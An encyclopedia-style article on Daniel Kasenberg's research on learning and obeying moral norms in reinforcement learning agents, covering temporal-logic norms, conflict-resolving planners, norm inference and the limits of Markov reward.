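# Daniel Kasenberg on norm learning and norm-aware planning for value-aligned agents

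## Kasenberg, the Tufts lab and the 2017 case against learning values only as rewards

Daniel Kasenberg is a computer scientist whose doctoral research was about artificial agents that learn moral and social norms, act on them and use them to explain their decisions. Kasenberg earned a degree in applied mathematics and computer science at the University of Waterloo, then began a doctorate in 2015 in Matthias Scheutz's Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University. In 2018, Kasenberg was a research intern at the AI company DeepMind, working on how reinforcement learning agents explore.

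In this research, a norm is a moral or social rule that people expect an agent to follow, and Kasenberg writes each norm as a logical formula. Much other work on giving machines human values instead represents what people want as a reward, a number that the machine tries to maximize, and has the machine work out that reward by watching people. In 2017 Kasenberg, Scheutz and their Tufts colleague Thomas Arnold argued that learning a reward is not enough. Kasenberg's later algorithms are attempts to supply what they thought was missing.

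### Rewards, policies and temporal logic

A Markov decision process (MDP) can model a robot that carries tea from a kitchen, along a corridor, to an office. The state at any moment is the room the robot is in and whether it holds a full cup. Its actions are to move, pick up, put down, wait and knock. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, so a move along a wet corridor might spill the tea one time in twenty. A reward function R gives a number to every transition, say 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step. The MDP also has a starting state and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot's task is to maximize the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t.

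A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state, or after each history. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, and the reward only on the latest transition. For example, the chance of a spill in the corridor doesn't depend on how the robot got there. Under this assumption, some stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, does as well as any other policy, so the robot doesn't need to remember its past.

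*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the task of finding a reward function that explains a set of recorded trajectories, given an MDP without its reward function. The learner typically looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is close to optimal. An observer who sees the robot walk three extra steps to avoid the wet floor can infer that its reward function penalizes the risk of a spill more than three extra steps.

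Now suppose the people in the office want the robot to knock before it comes in. Whether an entry is acceptable depends on what happened earlier, and the state described above holds no record of a knock. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express rules of this kind. It adds four operators to ordinary logic, in which ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then":

| Operator | Meaning | A norm for the tea robot |
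|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | G(knock → X wait): after knocking, wait a step |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬blockExit: never block the fire exit |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F cupReturned: bring the cup back at some point |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds until then | ¬inOffice U answered: stay out until someone answers |

In *Toward Agents that Can Learn and Obey Moral Norms*, a talk at Brown University, Kasenberg (2019) said that the attraction of LTL is its interpretability, since designers can use it to specify complex goals and constraints in a form that people can read.

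### The case for inferring values from behaviour

In a 2016 paper on research priorities, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a route to machine ethics. They argued that explicit rules are too rigid to carry over from one domain to another, and that a hand-written utility function cannot reproduce a body of law that people adapt to circumstances. A system that infers the preferences of a rational or nearly rational person from that person's behaviour needs neither. If it keeps observing people, it can also adapt as human values change.

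Two papers by Russell and colleagues made the case more precise. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a self-driving car with clean roads in mind. The reward produces good driving on those roads, but in snow the car optimises the same reward and drives too fast. The paper proposes treating the written reward only as an observation about what the designer wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The best solutions include active teaching by the human and active learning by the robot, so this version of IRL involves much more than silent observation.

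### The 2017 reply

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, agree that hard-coding morality from the top down is intractable, and they like IRL's focus on what a system does, which avoids questions about machine consciousness or personhood. But they object that people judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals as well as by visible behaviour. Their example is someone who opens a fire hydrant. The person intends to turn the valve, and the reason may be to put out a fire or to save a house. Norms matter too, since opening the hydrant to cool the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave may be kind but still break emergency water restrictions in a drought. A full account of the act also includes what the person would have done had there been no fire.

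They argue that a machine sharing space with people has to give such accounts, often while it is still acting, so that someone can correct a mistake before it compounds. Asked why it is standing in a queue, a robot might describe what it has learned standing in line is, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how queues work. A record of inferred preferences does not distinguish between these answers. Behaviour can also mislead observers about norms. If one carer calls a nurse for a patient in pain and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand, an observer sees two contradictory actions, even though both carers are following the same norm.

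Arnold and colleagues also raise the problem of bad examples. In their "ShopWorld", an agent with 50 dollars can buy a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 to it, or walk out without paying and risk a penalty of 100. Buying yields 30, while stealing yields 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that chance is below about 30 per cent. An IRL learner that watches such agents learns to shoplift. This is a weak point against IRL in particular, as the three more or less admit, because any method that learns morality from observation, including one that infers norms, will pick up the morals of whoever it observes. Their objection to IRL is that its opacity makes the damage harder to undo by other means, such as talking to the system.

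They also point out that a learner has no control over which situations it sees, and that in some of them it may never observe the right action. Part of the purpose of norms is to spare people from having to learn by experience, since nobody should have to try stabbing someone to find out that it is wrong.

### A two-action example

The technical core of the paper is a toy MDP with three states. Proposition p is true in s₀, q is true in s₁, and both r and s are true in s₂. From s₀ and from s₂ the only available action leads to s₁. At s₁ the agent has a choice: a₁ leads to s₂ and a₂ leads back to s₀. Two norms apply, which in LTL come out as

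- G(p → X(q ∧ X r)): after p, bring about q and then r;
- G(s → X(q ∧ X ¬r)): after s, bring about q and then something other than r.

The agent starts in s₀, where p holds, so it must go to s₁ and then take a₁ to reach r. That puts it in s₂, where s holds, so on its next visit to s₁ it must avoid r by taking a₂. This returns it to s₀, and the cycle repeats. Correct behaviour in s₁ therefore alternates between a₁ and a₂, although s₁ looks the same on every visit.

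For any Markov reward function over these three states, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, and such a policy takes the same action at s₁ every time. Arnold and colleagues put its failure rate at 50 per cent, which is too low. An agent that always takes a₁ is right on the first visit and wrong on every later one, and an agent that always takes a₂ is wrong on every visit. Randomising can lower the long-run failure rate, but only to one half. The norms amount to never making the same choice twice in a row, so an agent that takes a₁ with probability x goes wrong, in the long run, on a share x² + (1 − x)² of its visits, which is smallest only when x = 1/2.

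The conclusion also needs qualifying, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the alternating one. But no Markov reward can rank the alternating policy above all the stationary ones. If alternating is optimal, then a₁ and a₂ must both be optimal at s₁, so always taking either one is optimal too.

An ordinary reward works if the state records where the agent has just come from. Arnold and colleagues recognise this solution and call it "moral splitting". It divides s₁ into two states, one for arrivals from s₀ and one for arrivals from s₂. But they argue that IRL does not find the split. Storing the whole history would cover every possible norm, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. The 2018 paper develops this argument further with an experiment on a caregiving robot.

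### The hybrid proposal

Their alternative keeps reinforcement learning, but the agent maximises reward only among the options that satisfy a set of explicit norms as far as possible. In a 3 × 3 grid with two goal squares, a norm forbids the upper-left goal, which is easier to reach and may carry the higher reward. The agent learns to walk to the upper-right goal instead. A large enough penalty on the forbidden square would produce the same behaviour, so the example is no evidence that norms can express more than rewards. But a person can state the norm in one line without knowing the size of the other rewards. Arnold and colleagues expected agents to learn such norms from spoken instruction, or from observed behaviour by grammatical inference, a family of techniques for recovering a finite automaton from examples of sequences it accepts or rejects.

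### What later work proved about rewards

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, reduced the case against IRL to two independent criticisms: people may find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals may have a temporal structure too complex for a reward function to represent. The second criticism is mathematical and has since been treated thoroughly.

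Much of that treatment comes from David Abel, who hosted Kasenberg's 2019 talk and whose earlier work on ethical learning was one of the targets of the 2017 paper. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who wants a reward function that conveys a task to a learning agent. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that some tasks of each type cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the rest. Their simplest case has two states and two actions, and the agent should use a different action in each state. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so it also makes the two unacceptable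 policies optimal. Rewards fail in the 2017 example for much the same reason, except that the two actions there are taken on different visits to the same state.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each data point. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a matching reward if one exists and report failure otherwise. Another of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for anyone who hopes to learn values in one environment and use them in another.

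How widely results like these apply depends on how a task is defined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is a single stationary deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes it optimal. They prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, since real training rarely finds the best one. Under that definition, the limits are severe. No scalar Markov reward can reproduce a strict priority ordering, in which one objective always comes before another, except in degenerate cases. The 2017 hybrid proposal has this form because it puts norms before reward.

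*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a reward can express a set of preferences. If the preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rationality, a reward can express them, but it may have to depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, they must also satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, if the same transition t precedes two possible continuations A and B, the difference between their utilities may shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but it can't change sign. The toy MDP violates this axiom. Let A be "take a₁ at s₁" and B be "take a₂ at s₁". A is better after arriving from s₀, and B is better after arriving from s₂. The 2017 example was therefore sound, but its norms rule out only a Markov reward over that particular state space, not reward in general.

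Reinforcement learning researchers have largely responded by letting reward depend on history. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the relevant part of the history and assigns reward based on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as holding just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines reward as a function of history from the outset. Another option is to use several reward signals at once, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies.

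In a survey of goal languages, *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) rate temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. But it isn't simply the richer language. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and proved that LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot. They also observe that many existing methods for learning rewards still assume the Markov form. The 2017 criticism of that assumption has held up better than the rest of the case.

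### Whether written norms make a system accountable

Neither these theorems nor the toy MDP supports the other criticism, that IRL is opaque, because a representation's ability to track history doesn't determine whether people can read it. As Arnold and colleagues state it, the criticism is too strong. They write that IRL provides no values or utilities that someone could access and change, but IRL produces a reward function, which specifies such values. In ShopWorld it might have four entries: the value of the trinket, its price, the penalty for lingering and the penalty for getting caught. Anyone who read them would see why the agent steals and could raise the penalty for getting caught.

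A better version of the objection is that those entries don't represent the idea that theft is wrong. An agent that stops stealing when the penalty is raised can truthfully explain only that the penalty is now too high, whereas one that holds a norm against leaving with unpaid goods can cite the norm. The entries may also be a poor guide to the demonstrator's motives, because observed behaviour usually fits many reward functions. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further than the Tufts group did and proposes dropping the reward function, arguing that maximising it "destroys interpretability". ShopWorld suggests that this is too strong, because the numbers there are easy enough to read and the problem is what they leave out.

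LTL formulas also leave things out. Of the four elements in the hydrant example, an LTL norm directly supplies only the rule, without the reason for it or any record of intention. The two approaches are closer on counterfactuals than the 2017 paper implies, since an agent with a reward function and a model of its environment can work out what it would have done in other circumstances, though not which rule the alternative would have broken. Both approaches fail to capture some rules about what is possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, and show that Markov rewards typically cannot capture rules of this type. LTL cannot express this instruction either, because the truth of an LTL formula depends only on the sequence of events that takes place, not on others that could have.

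Arnold and colleagues place the burden of accounting for an agent's behaviour on the agent itself. Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, places it on the people who create, operate and control the system. On this view, a readable norm is useful evidence about a machine, but the company that deployed it must still answer for its effects. The 2017 paper reports no test of whether reading an agent's norms helps people predict or correct its behaviour. It also left much of the technical work for later. A method for obeying conflicting norms was then under review, and the paper called inferring norms from behaviour "a challenging problem".

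## Planning with conflicting norms and learning their weights, 2017 to 2018

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) published their method for conflicting norms, which had been under review in 2017, as *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. The paper describes a planner for agents that cannot obey all their norms at once and whose actions have uncertain outcomes. Existing methods from logic and planning could handle rules, but they could fail when the rules conflicted.

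### What goes wrong when norms conflict

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, and Oφ means that φ is obligatory. Two obligations Oφ and Oψ conflict when φ and ψ cannot both be done. Standard versions of the logic hold that if φ and ψ are each obligatory, then doing both is obligatory, and that if something is obligatory, so is everything it entails. But in a conflict, doing both is impossible, and an impossibility entails everything, so everything becomes obligatory. For example, a person who has promised to attend two meetings at noon would also be obligated to do things unrelated to either meeting. Logicians call this normative explosion. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that logicians can block it only by giving up or weakening principles that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

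Planners that use LTL have a different problem. A method that Xu Chu Ding and colleagues published in 2011 finds the policy most likely to satisfy a formula, and an agent with several norms can use it by joining them into one long formula. But if a robot must keep every room clean at all times in a home where someone keeps making messes, its chance of success is zero whatever it does. The planner therefore rates a robot that cleans all day no higher than one that never leaves its dock. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (2018), Kasenberg's summary of the doctoral research, defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the probability of obeying all the norms together is zero, so even a single impossible norm counts as a conflict.

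Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner works out how closely an agent can follow its norms in a given environment and lets it violate the rest as little as possible, without trying to repair the logic. They first propose a strict ranking of norms, with numerical weights only to settle ties within a rank, but the algorithm uses only weights.

### How the planner works

Each norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where w is a positive weight and φ is an LTL formula. Software turns the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that reads which propositions are true at each step. The automaton has pairs of state sets, (Fin, Inf). It accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the states in Fin only finitely often and visits some state in Inf infinitely often. The accepted runs are exactly those that satisfy φ. For "always clean", two states are enough. The automaton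 stays in the first as long as "clean" is true, and moves permanently to the second once "clean" is false.

At every time step the agent picks a physical action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though the step had not happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight. The violation cost of an endless run is

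Viol = Σₜ γᵗ w xₜ

where xₜ is 1 if the agent suspends the norm at step t and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the discount factor. Costs for different norms add up. Kasenberg puts the same idea in terms of the trajectory: find the smallest set of time steps whose omission leaves a trajectory that satisfies the norm, and take its discounted size.

The planner then builds a product MDP, in which each state combines a state of the world with a state of every automaton and so records the history the norms depend on. The 2017 paper called for "moral splitting" of states, and here the formulas determine the split. An extra state before the first one lets the agent suspend a norm from the start.

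Next the planner looks for end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. A component is accepting if an agent that keeps visiting all of it satisfies the automata's conditions. Within each accepting component, value iteration finds the lowest expected violation cost by repeatedly updating the estimate for each state from the estimates for its possible successors. The lowest-cost behaviour may skip a state that the agent must visit infinitely often to satisfy an automaton's condition. Taking an occasional random action solves this but causes some extra violations. In practice Kasenberg and Scheutz keep only the lowest-cost actions and search again for accepting components among them, which was enough in every domain they tried. A second round of value iteration covers the rest of the product MDP and steers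 the agent away from states with no route to an accepting component.

The agent does all of this before it acts. While acting, it rereads its history at every step and may change its earlier decisions about which norms it suspended. For example, the norm G(promise → F tea) requires a robot that promises tea to eventually bring it. If the only kettle breaks after the robot makes the promise, the norm's automaton is left in a state that still requires tea. On rereading its history, the robot marks the norm as suspended at the moment of the promise, adds the norm's weight to its cost once, and returns the automaton to the state where no tea is owed. To do this, the agent tracks every product state compatible with its history, along with the lowest cost Cₜ of having reached it. It picks the state that minimises Cₜ + γᵗ⁺¹ Viol\*, where Viol\* is the lowest expected cost from then on.

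The method fails if the example is changed so that the norm is just F tea ("eventually tea") and the kettle is broken from the start. Omitting steps can remove an event from the record, but it can't add one that never happens, so no set of omissions satisfies the norm. There is then no accepting component, and the planner again can't rank policies. The problem doesn't arise in the published tests, where every norm is an "always" rule.

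### The vacuum robot

The tests use a simulated vacuum robot that shares two rooms with a person. At each step the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in the first three scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming drains the robot's battery and docking recharges it. The discount factor is 0.99, and the robot has up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
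| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully satisfy. It vacuums for as long as its battery allows and then docks, because leaving the floor dirty for a few time steps violates the norm less than running out of battery and leaving it dirty forever.

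The second scenario adds the norm against damage and a puddle that would harm the robot but evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, whereas the penalty for one step of damage is 200. The robot waits, and meanwhile cleans the other room if the person makes a mess there.

In the third scenario, the robot encounters broken glass, which does not evaporate and can injure the person. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuums it up instead, because the penalty for the resulting damage is only 200.

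In the last scenario the robot can also warn the person, who is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach the person, and the call is still going on with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor permanently after the warning adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never clears the glass.

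This last result is sensitive to the discount factor, γ. Nearly all of the 103.96 penalty comes from the floor staying dirty forever, which counts as 100 steps only because γ is 0.99. For a general γ, the penalty for warning is 4γ + 1/(1 − γ), which passes 200 when γ is about 0.9949. At γ = 0.995 it is 203.98, and the robot should damage itself and clear the glass. A designer could easily choose 0.995 over 0.99 for technical reasons, without intending any judgement about how much each norm matters.

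Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future costs to keep the total finite, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. An injury 1,000 steps from now has a discounted cost of 40,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7, which is less than the cost of leaving the floor dirty for two steps today. Of the alternatives they mention, a fixed time horizon also neglects the distant future. Average cost per step gives no weight to any violation that eventually stops, so a robot that minimised it would have no reason to prevent a one-off injury.

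The scenarios show that the planner correctly computes the behavior its weights imply. They are weak evidence that this behavior is good by human standards, because Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves and judged the results only against what Kasenberg calls "our intuition about the right behavior".

### Learning the weights from behaviour

The planner takes its weights as given. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, also from 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm that computes weights for the relative importance of a given set of LTL norms from recorded behaviour. According to Kasenberg's doctoral summary, the algorithm looks for weights that minimise the relative entropy between the policy implied by the recorded trajectories and the policy the planner would compute with those weights, both on the product MDP. For two distributions p and q over actions, relative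 entropy is Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge.

The search combines gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the relative entropy, with fixed-point iteration, which feeds each result back in until it stops changing. The iteration is probably necessary because recordings contain only physical actions, so an observer has to guess which norms the demonstrator was suspending, and the best guess depends on the weights. The summary gives experimental results for the planner but not for this algorithm.

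Such an algorithm could learn only the ratios between weights from behaviour, because doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged. The vacuum robot example shows how loosely behaviour constrains even those ratios. Suppose an observer knows every weight except the one on damage. Seeing the robot wait for the puddle shows that the weight is above about 3, and seeing it clear the glass shows that the weight is below about 5,001. The robot's choice in the phone call case raises the lower bound to 104. Any value between 104 and 5,001 explains all three choices equally well.

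Assuming the wrong discount factor can also distort the inferred weights. For example, a demonstrator with a damage weight of 200 and a discount factor of 0.995 might clear the glass when a warning was possible. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that the damage weight is below 104, mistaking the demonstrator's patience for a lack of concern about damage.

Later researchers have worked on the same problem without assuming that the norms are known. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes learning weighted constraints from expert behaviour in domains where social norms may conflict. One component of the method uses inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit examples.

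### Small domains and missing obligations

The 2018 planner needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for each physical action, and the automata also multiply the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested heuristics for picking out the relevant norms. But Scheutz and Little later conceded, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, that the methods in this line of work were feasible only in small domains and did not represent obligations and prohibitions explicitly. Their new method watches norm-following agents and treats an action as obligatory in a state if every agent observed there takes it. If the agents differ, it treats their actions as permitted. This method is much simpler, but it assumes that actions always succeed, so it can't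 handle uncertain outcomes as the 2018 planner could.

Kasenberg had already conceded in the doctoral summary that LTL lacks deontic operators and cannot support complex reasoning about duties. The formula G ¬danger describes a course of events without danger, but it does not express that danger *ought* not to occur. The planner treats it as an obligation only because a designer put it on the list of norms. Neufeld's TU Wien dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), illustrates this limitation with a traffic example. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To apply this, an agent must recognise that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the prohibition, and that certain conditions count as unsafe. A designer can encode all of this by hand in one LTL formula, but the agent cannot derive it.

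Neufeld calls the Kasenberg–Scheutz planner promising because it was the only approach to ethical reinforcement learning in the dissertation's survey that could handle conflicting norms. Neufeld also criticises it for requiring complete knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities and for being unable to handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once an agent has broken another duty. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind gets too close, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front.

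The criticism about contrary-to-duty obligations seems too strong. It applies to planners that join all norms into one formula, because breaking the first duty makes the whole formula false and the second duty no longer makes a difference. But Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm its own automaton and penalty. A driver who suspends the first norm still incurs a further penalty for breaking the second, and so has a reason to slow down. Neufeld's later papers correctly make the milder point that the 2018 paper mentions neither these obligations nor permissions.

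*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) replaces the 2018 planner's logic with one that has explicit obligations and prohibitions, norms whose application depends on what agents believe, and norms about when other norms apply. An agent still chooses the decision that minimises the weighted violations, much as in the earlier planner.

### Restraining bolts

Neufeld avoided the need for known transition probabilities by letting the agent learn by trial and error. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019, naming it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. It gives a learning agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that this backfires with conditional norms. "If you are at a tree,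 do not cut wood" is true at every step spent away from trees, so an agent can collect the reward by dawdling. In their example, with a discount factor of 0.9, no reward works, because it must exceed 103.1 to stop a travelling merchant from cutting wood but stay below 60.0 to keep the merchant from loitering in a bandit-infested area instead of going to market.

Their normative restraining bolt punishes violations instead. After each violation, it resets the automaton so that the next one can be detected. For duties that last over a period, the reset rule resembles suspension in the 2018 planner. But designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan require designers only to rank the norms. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each norm as a separate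 objective. An algorithm computes the smallest penalties that make the agent strictly prioritize higher-ranked norms, and they prove that an optimal policy under those penalties respects the ranking.

In one test, the merchant's first duty is to reach the market by sunset and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. It crosses one dangerous area because there is no other way, but avoids the next even though the route through it has more to collect. The computed penalties are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger, so ranking the norms by weight would reverse the merchant's priorities. The penalty for missing the market is probably smaller because the merchant earns its ordinary rewards there and needs little extra pressure to go.

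A strict ranking would also settle the vacuum robot's last dilemma. If avoiding damage always comes before politeness and clean floors, the robot warns the person and leaves the glass, whatever the discount factor. But Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions will never leave a garage where there is no risk of one. Real priorities have to allow some trade-offs, as the 2018 weights did.

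The 2025 method also needed about two and a half hours and nearly 256 gigabytes of memory to compute penalties for the merchant's two norms. The 2026 version feeds the automaton states into a neural network and searches for good penalties by training agents with different ones. It scores each agent on its task performance and its compliance, multiplying compliance with each norm by bᵏ, where k is the norm's rank. A large b approximates a strict ranking. With a small b, a big improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one. Designers no longer set the penalties by hand, but they still have to choose b and the ranks.

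Neufeld and colleagues tested this in the game Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts and a higher-ranking norm to eat one before the score reaches 100. An agent trained with PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, broke the higher norm in under 4 per cent of games, compared with 73 per cent for an agent without norms. It ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one the higher norm requires. With DQN, another standard algorithm, the agent broke the higher norm in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. The search covered 100 sets of penalties, with five agents for each set and about five hours per agent, or roughly 2,500 hours of processor time for two norms. When the agents had to learn from screen images, training failed on the conflicting norms because the penalty for not eating a ghost came too long after the choices that led to it.

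## Learning norms from behaviour, compared with learning rewards, 2017 to 2018

The planner and the weight-learning algorithm both start from norms that someone has already written down. In their 2017 paper on apprenticeship learning, Kasenberg and Scheutz had studied how an agent might find the norms itself. An apprentice watches a demonstrator act in an MDP and searches for an LTL formula that explains the recorded trajectories. In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues named this task norm inference and compared it with IRL.

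### How the search works

Some formulas fit all behaviour and so explain none of it. "The door is always either open or not open" is true of every trajectory. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore compare the demonstrator with an agent that picks its actions at random, and score each candidate formula φ by

Obj(φ) = Viol_φ(demonstrator) − Viol_φ(random agent)

where Viol is the planner's violation cost, without weights. A good norm has a very negative score, because the demonstrator violates it much less than a random agent would. The formula about the door scores zero. The search also tries to keep formulas short, counting every symbol. Since the best-fitting formula is rarely the shortest, each run returns a list of Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning those that no other formula in the run beats on both fit and length. Designers must then choose from the list.

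The search uses genetic programming. It starts with 100 formulas. Over 50 generations, it swaps and alters parts of them and keeps the better ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz considered only formulas that begin with G ("always").

They give two ways to calculate the demonstrator's violation cost. The outcome-based version uses only the states the demonstrator visited, and assumes random behaviour after the recording ends. In the action-based version, the apprentice first finds the lowest-cost interpretation of each trajectory, which identifies the steps at which the demonstrator must have suspended the norm. This determines the state of the norm's automaton at every step. The apprentice then notes which actions the demonstrator took in each state of the product MDP, and builds a policy that picks at random among those actions, or among all available actions in states the demonstrator never reached.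 The violation cost is the average cost this policy would incur, so it reflects a demonstrator's attempts to obey even when they failed through bad luck.

This is a narrow notion of trying, because the average comes from the environment's true transition probabilities, which the method assumes everyone knows. So a nurse who gives the wrong medicine, believing it is the right one, would look like someone with no norm of helping patients.

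### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

SlimChance is a world with one good state and one bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, and "notry" always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator follows the norm G good, so it always tries. In three trajectories of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

With outcome-based scoring, Kasenberg and Scheutz found the correct formula, G good, in only 2 of 20 runs. The other 18 produced G ⊥ ("always false"), which nothing can satisfy. With action-based scoring, they found G good in all 20 runs. Even the two outcome-based successes depended on luck. Thirty tries have a 74 per cent chance of all failing, and the demonstrator would then have scored slightly worse than a random agent, which can expect to be in the good state one step in 200. It is also odd that the two formulas tied at −0.314.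 Every agent violates an impossible norm equally, so G ⊥ should score zero. The software may have mishandled it.

The action-based result of 20 out of 20 is a little weaker than it sounds, because it means only that the correct formula made the list in every run. In five runs the list also included G(good ∨ X good), "always good now or at the next step". This formula is longer but fit better, scoring −0.940 against −0.462 for the correct one (lower is better), because each visit to the good state satisfies it for two steps. A designer who cared more about fit than brevity would therefore have picked the wrong norm.

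CleaningWorld has 77 states and a vacuum robot with a small battery. The norm is G((X vacuum) U roomClean), or "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The demonstrator vacuums twice, recharges, vacuums twice more and recharges again, and the recording stops with one unit of dirt left. Both scoring methods returned G roomClean ("the room is always clean") and G(F roomClean) ("at every point, the room will eventually be clean") in all 20 runs. The search generated the original formula but never returned it among the best, because G(F roomClean) is shorter and scores slightly better.

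Kasenberg and Scheutz say that G roomClean is arguably the better description because it is simpler and produces identical trajectories. The trajectories are identical in this room, but they also want to apply learned norms to new problems, where the two norms could produce different behaviour. For example, G roomClean gives a robot a reason to shut the door to keep a messy person out, while the original norm requires only that it vacuum whenever the room is dirty.

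On CleaningWorld, action-based runs took about nine hours on average, and outcome-based runs took more than five. Kasenberg and Scheutz call scalability the method's major drawback. They also concede that simple rewards could express both tasks and that IRL would probably learn them faster, so these experiments show only that norm inference can work.

### The caregiving robot

The 2018 paper looks for a task on which IRL fails. A robot looks after a patient who sometimes signals consent to care and sometimes withdraws it. Once the patient consents, the robot should give care at every step until the patient withdraws consent. After that it should give none until the patient consents again. In LTL, the norm is

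G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

As written, the formula also requires patients to keep changing their minds, because φ U ψ is true only if ψ eventually happens. If a patient consented and never withdrew, the robot would violate the norm whatever it did. This makes no difference in the simulation, where each signal arrives with probability 0.1 at every step.

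The state records whether the robot gave care at the last step and whether the patient is signalling now, but not what the patient currently wants. In each of 500 trials, Kasenberg and colleagues had their norm planner demonstrate the correct behaviour in 30 trajectories of 30 steps. They used a standard IRL algorithm to infer a reward from these, then ran the resulting policy for another 30 trajectories of the same length. The policy took the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps in every trial. Their explanation is that the right action depends on the patient's last signal, which the state doesn't contain, so no Markov reward can produce it.

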